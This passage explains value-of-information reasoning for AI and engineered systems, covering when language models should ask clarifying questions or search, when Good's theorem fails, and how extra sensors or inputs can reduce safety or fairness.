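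The method accounts for stakes through the utility it assigns to a correct answer. Dong and colleagues used the same method to guess animals, where a correct answer was worth 1, and to diagnose patients, where it was worth 10. At 90% confidence, even perfect information could add only 0.1 to the expected utility in the animal game, but it could add 1 in the diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method should therefore keep asking questions much longer when diagnosing a patient.

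In one case, a simpler method, which asks questions until the model is 90% confident, stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, even though the next question still had an estimated value of 0.70. The value-of-information (VoI) method asked four more questions and correctly diagnosed constipation. When the task was to guess an animal, the VoI method stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the simpler method took seventeen.

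Across all patients, GPT-4.1 with the VoI method reached the right diagnosis 78% of the time, after about eight questions. With the 90% rule, it did so 65% of the time, after six or seven questions. Always asking ten questions also led to the right diagnosis 78% of the time, so the VoI method needed about two fewer questions per patient than that approach but was no more accurate.

The rule did worse as the penalty for each question increased. The table compares its combined score for animals and patients, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, with that of the best other method at each penalty.

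| Cost per question | VoI method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The VoI method's lead at low costs is impressive because the researchers chose each alternative after trying nine settings. At a cost of 0.20, however, the best alternative was to ask nothing. With correct probabilities, a rule that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost can't do worse on average than asking nothing. The VoI method's score of −0.96 therefore suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher.

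Two simplifications limit what we can conclude about safety from these results. All wrong diagnoses had the same utility, so a missed appendicitis counted as no worse than a missed case of constipation. The model also started with a complete list of 15 diseases, so the experiment did not test what happens when the true disease is missing from the list.

### Asking first or being corrected later

Acting can also produce information. If an assistant drafts an email to the wrong person, the user will notice and correct it, which may take less time than answering a question about every email. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility in a method called REVOIR. A language model writes down several guesses about what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates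 the user's answer to a question and the user's correction of a mistake. REVOIR asks only if the expected value of asking is higher than

expected value of acting now + expected value after a correction − cost of the correction.

Suppose an assistant is 80% sure which of two people called Sam should get an email. Reaching the right Sam is worth 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
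|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 1 − 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Write a draft and let the user correct it | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.1) | 0.98 |
| Send it now, if a mistake does no harm | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
| Send it now, if a mistake does harm worth 5 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 | −0.20 |

The assistant should draft an email without asking, but it should ask before sending it unless it is sure enough that sending is right. How sure it must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a mistake would do no harm, the assistant should send the email once it is more than 90% sure. If the email contains confidential files and a mistake would do harm worth 5, it should be more than 98.3% sure. If the designer leaves harm out of the calculation, the assistant will ask too rarely before irreversible actions.

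Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. In the kitchen, asking more questions didn't guarantee better results. REVOIR, which had other users' preferences as examples, satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many, and a model that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

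On the factual questions, the researchers also ran a version that chose its clarifying questions by expected information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, this version was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked considerably more questions. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on corrections and needed fewer clarifications in total. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, only REVOIR did so.

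More reasoning did not have the same effect. Without REVOIR, GPT-5.4-mini asked very little at reasoning settings above low, and its answers did not consistently improve. It apparently used the extra reasoning to work out an answer rather than to check for missing information.

These experiments show that the rule can reduce the number of questions a model asks, but they don't show that it prevents harm. On the factual questions, the penalty depended only on the length of the messages, so a wrong answer was penalized only for the time the user spent reading and correcting it. In the kitchen experiment, the score counted preferences, so an allergy would have counted no more than a preference for serving drinks first. REVOIR also considers only one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are more useful together than separately.

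### Looking up an answer

A model can also get information without troubling the user, for instance by searching a collection of documents. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, studied when this is worth the time and expense. In their setting, a correct answer earns 1 if the model gives it at once and γ, a number below 1, if the model looks something up first. A wrong answer earns 0. The model should look something up if

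γ × *P*(correct after looking it up) ≥ *P*(correct now).

If γ is 0.5 and the model would be right 58% of the time after a search, it should search whenever it is less than 29% sure of its answer.

A model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. *Calibration error* is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this gap was 0.618 on questions about obscure facts. The researchers reduced it to 0.029 by replacing each stated confidence with the model's actual success rate at that confidence level on other questions. They then put the corrected figure in the prompt and let the model decide.

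| Policy | Questions looked up | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look anything up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look it up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, without step-by-step reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, with reasoning and corrected confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

So a large improvement in calibration brought only a small improvement in reward. One possible reason is that a model can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model is right 22.6% of the time and states 22.6% confidence for every question, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to look up.

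The policy with the highest reward also gave fewer correct answers than looking everything up, because of how the rewards were set. Looking something up reduced the reward for a correct answer by 35% to 90%, while a wrong answer was no worse than no answer. A designer worried about false medical or legal information would have to give wrong answers a negative reward, and the model would then search much more often.

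Weak arithmetic does not seem to be the main obstacle to deciding when to check before answering. In one game, one of three boxes contained a prize, and Qwen3-8B could guess at once or first open boxes to check them, which reduced the prize. It followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it was told the probability that each box held the prize, compared with 23% when it wasn't.

Giving a model wrong probabilities can be worse than giving it none. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues trained the model to read data files whose format it had to guess or test. A small predictor estimated the format from the file's name. With these estimates, the average reward was 0.269, compared with 0.259 for a model trained without them. When the researchers altered the estimates to give 95% probability to the wrong formats, the reward fell to 0.203. The model relied on the estimates and skipped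 tests that would have revealed the mistake.

The same could happen with a rare danger, and the usual calibration checks would be unlikely to reveal it. The probability of an emergency vehicle at the junction is 0.01, and even the corrected calibration error of 0.029 is almost three times that. A model that always put the probability at zero would still have a calibration error of only 0.01, and it would never have a reason to ask.

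## When does a further observation make a system less safe?

An extra observation may seem harmless at worst, because the system can always ignore it. I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. Under certain conditions, a decision-maker who makes a free observation before acting never has lower expected utility than one who acts at once. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. In the notation used for value of information, the theorem is

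Σₒ *P*(*o*) maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *o*] ≥ maxₐ Σₒ *P*(*o*) E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *o*].

On the left, the decision-maker picks the best action for each reading, whereas on the right one action has to serve for all readings. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to setting taxes. If every US state adopts the tax regime that maximizes its residents' total income, the country's total income is at least as high as it would be under any single national regime.

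The guarantee depends on four conditions:

- The system's probabilities are correct. Otherwise it may expect a gain and suffer a loss.
- It makes the best use of the reading, which means updating by Bayes' rule and then taking the action with the highest expected utility.
- The observation takes no money, time or missed opportunity.
- Making the observation doesn't change anything that the outcome depends on.

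Even when all four hold, the theorem is only about expected utility, and a system can gain utility while causing more accidents.

### More utility and more crashes

At the junction, a vehicle without sensors always yields, so it loses 2 each time and never crashes. Suppose the designer adds a siren sensor that detects 95% of emergency vehicles and gives a false alarm at 1% of the junctions without one. When the sensor is silent, the probability of an emergency vehicle falls from 1% to 0.05%. Driving on then has an expected loss of 0.51, which is less than the loss of 2 from yielding, so the vehicle drives on.

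It now crashes when an emergency vehicle comes and the sensor misses it, which happens at 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of junctions. It yields at 0.0095 + 0.0099 = 0.0194 of them. The average loss is

0.0005 × 1,000 + 0.0194 × 2 = 0.54.

The sensor has reduced the average loss by almost three quarters, but a vehicle that never crashed now crashes at 5 junctions in 10,000. If the losses assigned to crashes and delays are right, the time saved outweighs the crashes. However, a designer who bought the sensor to prevent crashes has made the vehicle less safe.

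A fixed limit on harm prevents this trade. Suppose the vehicle may fail to yield to at most 1% of emergency vehicles. The sensor misses 5% of them, so a vehicle that follows a fixed rule for each reading must yield even when the sensor detects nothing, which makes the sensor useless. Two such sensors whose misses are independent would both miss only 0.25%, so the vehicle could drive on whenever neither detects an emergency vehicle.

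| Rule | Average loss | Crashes per 10,000 junctions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| One sensor, drive on if it is silent | 0.54 | 5 | No |
| Two sensors, drive on if both are silent | 0.08 | 0.25 | Yes |

The limit also changes how the sensors combine. Judged by average loss, they are substitutes, because the first is worth 1.46 and the second adds only 0.45. Under the limit they become complements, since one sensor alone is worth 0 but the pair is worth 1.92. A designer who buys sensors one at a time would therefore see no benefit from the first and stop before reaching the safe combination. The pair's value also depends on the sensors' misses being independent, and two microphones on the same roof may both miss a siren when a lorry passes.

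These figures hold only if the designer knows the sensor's miss rate. If a sensor that missed 5% of emergency vehicles on the test track misses 30% in city traffic, the average loss is 3.03, which is higher than with no sensor. Adding the sensor increases the average loss once the true miss rate exceeds about 20%.

### Preferring not to know

Good's proof assigns each event a single probability. A cautious designer may instead give the system a range of probabilities and have it take the action whose worst expected loss across that range is lowest. Such a system can have reason to avoid free information.

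Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short aisle or a long one. The short aisle is blocked half the time, and taking it results in a loss of 10 when it is blocked and no loss when it is clear. The long aisle always results in a loss of 6. A lamp at the entrance is green half the time, but nobody has told the robot what the colour means. Without looking at the lamp, the robot takes the short aisle, which has an expected loss of 5.

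If the robot sees a green lamp, it needs the probability that the aisle is blocked given a green lamp. The probability that the lamp is green and the aisle is blocked could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the conditional probability could be anything from 0 to 1. In the least favourable case the aisle is certainly blocked, so the robot takes the long aisle and loses 6. The same reasoning applies if the lamp isn't green. The robot can work this out beforehand, and by its own standard it should accept a loss of up to 1 to avoid seeing the lamp.

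This widening of a probability range, whatever the result of an observation, is called *dilation*. *Demystifying Dilation*, by Pedersen and Wheeler, credits Seidenfeld and Wasserman with the first systematic study of it, published in 1993. Some critics consider dilation so absurd that they reject probability ranges altogether and would have the robot use single probabilities. Others keep the ranges but restrict updating. The philosopher Henry Kyburg, for example, always used the most precise estimate available, which here would be the original 50%.

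Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation requires a possible connection between the two events. They measure the connection by

*P*(blocked and green) / (*P*(blocked) × *P*(green)),

which equals 1 when the events are independent. If the robot knows that the ratio is 1, its probability stays at 50% whatever the colour. In the warehouse the ratio could be anything from 0 to 2. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most startling examples of dilation seem paradoxical because they present two events as independent while leaving room for a connection. This reply is helpful in practice, because it turns a puzzle about rationality into a question that the designer can investigate. A few hundred records of the lamp and the aisle would show what the colour means.

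Another reply is to count an agent as valuing evidence if it defers to its better-informed self. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, argues that a rational agent with a range of probabilities still does this, even though Good's theorem does not hold for such an agent. A designer can also give the robot a different decision rule, which rejects an action only when another is better under every probability in the range. Looking at the lamp is then always permissible, although declining to look may be too.

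The harm came from letting the robot reconsider after each reading. In an engineered system, the designer has a simpler remedy, which is to compare complete plans before the robot looks at anything and have it keep to the chosen one. The plan "take the short aisle whatever the lamp shows" has an expected loss of 5 under every probability in the range, so looking at the lamp does not increase the expected loss of a robot that follows this plan.

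Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which even a person who assigns a single probability to each possibility should not look. A clock has one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, and a glance only narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring places. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer becomes 67% confident that the number is even, when it is odd. If a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1 for a win, somebody who doesn't look will buy neither, and somebody who looks will always buy the losing one.

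The example assumes that the viewer can't tell exactly what the glance revealed. Anyone who knew that it had left only 52, 53 and 54 as possible positions could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers hold that people can always tell what their evidence is, but Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious for human perception. This uncertainty is much less of a problem for a digital sensor, which outputs a definite number. The designer can record how often each number appears at each true position, and the system can then update on the number itself.

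### When looking changes the outcome

Good's theorem also fails if the observation affects what happens next. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives the example of a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The reader can find out who the villain is before choosing, but this would spoil the novel.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes a person would take without further evidence and puts $1 in that box. Somebody then offers the person a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. The person can expect $1 by choosing without the note, but anyone who reads it will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

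If other drivers have learned that a certain kind of vehicle yields at every junction, they may pull out in front of it. A new sensor that lets the vehicle drive on makes their predictions wrong, so crash rates that the designer calculated from the drivers' old behaviour may be too low. Testing the sensor in only a few vehicles first could reveal this before it affects many people.

### When a decision depends on the wrong thing

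An observation can improve decisions on average and still make them depend on something they should not. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In their causal diagram, an applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and that quality affects their grade. Gender has no effect on the grade. The model's inputs are gender and high school.

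The researchers define a *response incentive* on a variable *X* to mean that every optimal policy would change some of its decisions if *X* were different. The designer can test whether one is possible in two steps:

1. Remove the arrow into the decision from every observation that is useless for it.
2. Check whether a chain of arrows still leads from *X* to the decision.

The arrow from gender is removed because gender doesn't help predict the grade. The school does help, so its arrow stays, which leaves a chain from race through the school to the predicted grade. Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is *counterfactually unfair*, meaning that some applicants would get a different prediction if their race had been different. Better training can't remove this unfairness, because it makes the model more accurate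 and even the optimal policies are unfair. Removing the model's access to the school breaks the chain.

The designer could not have found the problem by measuring value of information. Once the model has the school, race adds no information about the grade, so its value is 0 even though the predictions respond to race. After the designer removes the school, race can have a positive value, but the predictions no longer respond to race. A designer who later adds a feature that happens to correlate with race may therefore bring the unfairness back.

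Removing the school usually makes predictions less accurate, so fairness conflicts with using all the available evidence. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* uses Good's proof to defend using all evidence, and discusses the apparent conflict with rules against discrimination. Good's theorem can't resolve this conflict, because it takes the utilities as given and the university's objective includes only accuracy.

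Dependence can also be desirable. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may want an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button. So the designer has to decide which influences are acceptable and check each new observation against that decision. The diagram shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is, and the designer has to know what causes what in order to draw it.

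### Shortcuts that a new input makes available

A trained system may not make the best use of a new input, contrary to Good's second condition. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to put a pen into a holder by imitating human demonstrations. Like many robots, it received camera images and measurements of its own arm's position. All the demonstrations took place at a table 80 cm high. The results table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

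| Inputs | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and arm position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Cameras and arm position, with random noise in the arm's height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Cameras only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Wider-angle cameras only | 30 | 30 | 29 |

A robot that observes its arm's position could succeed in training by memorising which movement follows each position, but this doesn't work when the table is higher or lower. When the researchers shifted the position readings by hand to match the new table height, the robot succeeded every time. The best version had one fewer observation and a better view of the task, but every version was perfect at 80 cm, the training height, so a test under training conditions would not have shown the difference.

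*When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains why training favours the shortcut. A few clean numbers about the arm reduce the training error faster than subtle changes in an image, so the part of the network that processes images learns too little. In the paper's tests, policies with both inputs did 15.8% worse than policies with images alone. The researchers then let a policy with both inputs take over an images-only run for ten steps at a time. This did little harm to performance while the arm was continuing a movement, but noticeably reduced it when the arm had to locate an object.

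Their remedy keeps both inputs. It estimates the probability ρ that the arm is changing from one movement to another, and multiplies the size of each learning step for the arm-position part of the network by 1 − ρ. The network then has to learn from the images when they matter most. Policies trained this way did better than policies trained on images alone.

Removing an input may not work if another can replace it. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone's policy had learned to copy its last velocity command. When the researchers withheld the command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. Sometimes adding an observation solves the problem. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) reports that a robot pulled objects out of clutter more gently when it could sense force. The researchers suspect that the version without force sensing had learned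 from coincidental cues because it lacked the signal the human demonstrators were reacting to.

Designers can look for shortcuts by changing conditions that were constant in training, as Zhao and colleagues did with the table. They should repeat this test after adding any input, because a system that passed without the input may fail with it.

### The cost of taking the measurement

Waiting for another observation can be more harmful than acting under uncertainty. Doctors who suspect sepsis often can't safely wait for a blood culture result, but they can start treatment and revise it when the result arrives. When no provisional action like this is available, the designer has to weigh the expected harm from waiting against the observation's expected benefit.

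The measurement itself can also be dangerous. In the chest pain example, about 27 in 1,000 patients with a negative blood test are having a heart attack. Suppose angiography seriously injures 5 patients in 1,000, and that such an injury is as bad as a missed heart attack. Testing all these patients would do more good than harm. But in a group where only 1 in 1,000 is having a heart attack, the same test would seriously injure five patients for each heart attack it found. The designer should subtract the risk of the test from its value separately for each kind of patient.

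Observations can also invade *privacy*, often by revealing more than the decision requires. A microphone that detects sirens picks up conversations on the pavement, and an applicant's school may indicate the applicant's race. The remedy is to keep only the information that determines which actions are acceptable. A vehicle needs to know only whether there is a siren and where it is coming from, so it can delete the recording. Asking fewer questions also helps. In Wu and colleagues' tests, about three planned questions gave chatbots most of the benefit of a full personal profile.

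People may give wrong answers, especially when a certain answer gets them what they want. Suppose a chatbot gives cautious advice to everyone, and its designer then lets it give riskier advice to users who say they are adults. If 10% of users are minors and 60% of those claim to be adults, 6 in every 100 users are minors who receive advice meant for adults, up from none before the chatbot asked. As with the siren sensor, the harm comes from dropping a precaution because of an unreliable observation. The designer can let any answer add a precaution but require stronger evidence before an answer removes one.

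Finally, *sensors fail*. If the siren sensor breaks and stops reporting sirens, the vehicle drives on at every junction, with an average loss of 10. The vehicle cannot tell a broken sensor from the absence of a siren, so the new sensor has created a new blind spot. If the sensor is broken at 5% of junctions, the crash rate roughly doubles, from 5 to nearly 10 per 10,000. Average loss barely reflects this danger, since the sensor would have to be broken at 15% of junctions before the vehicle's average loss exceeded that of always yielding. The designer can have the sensor play and detect a test tone at regular intervals, and have the vehicle yield at every junction after a failed test.
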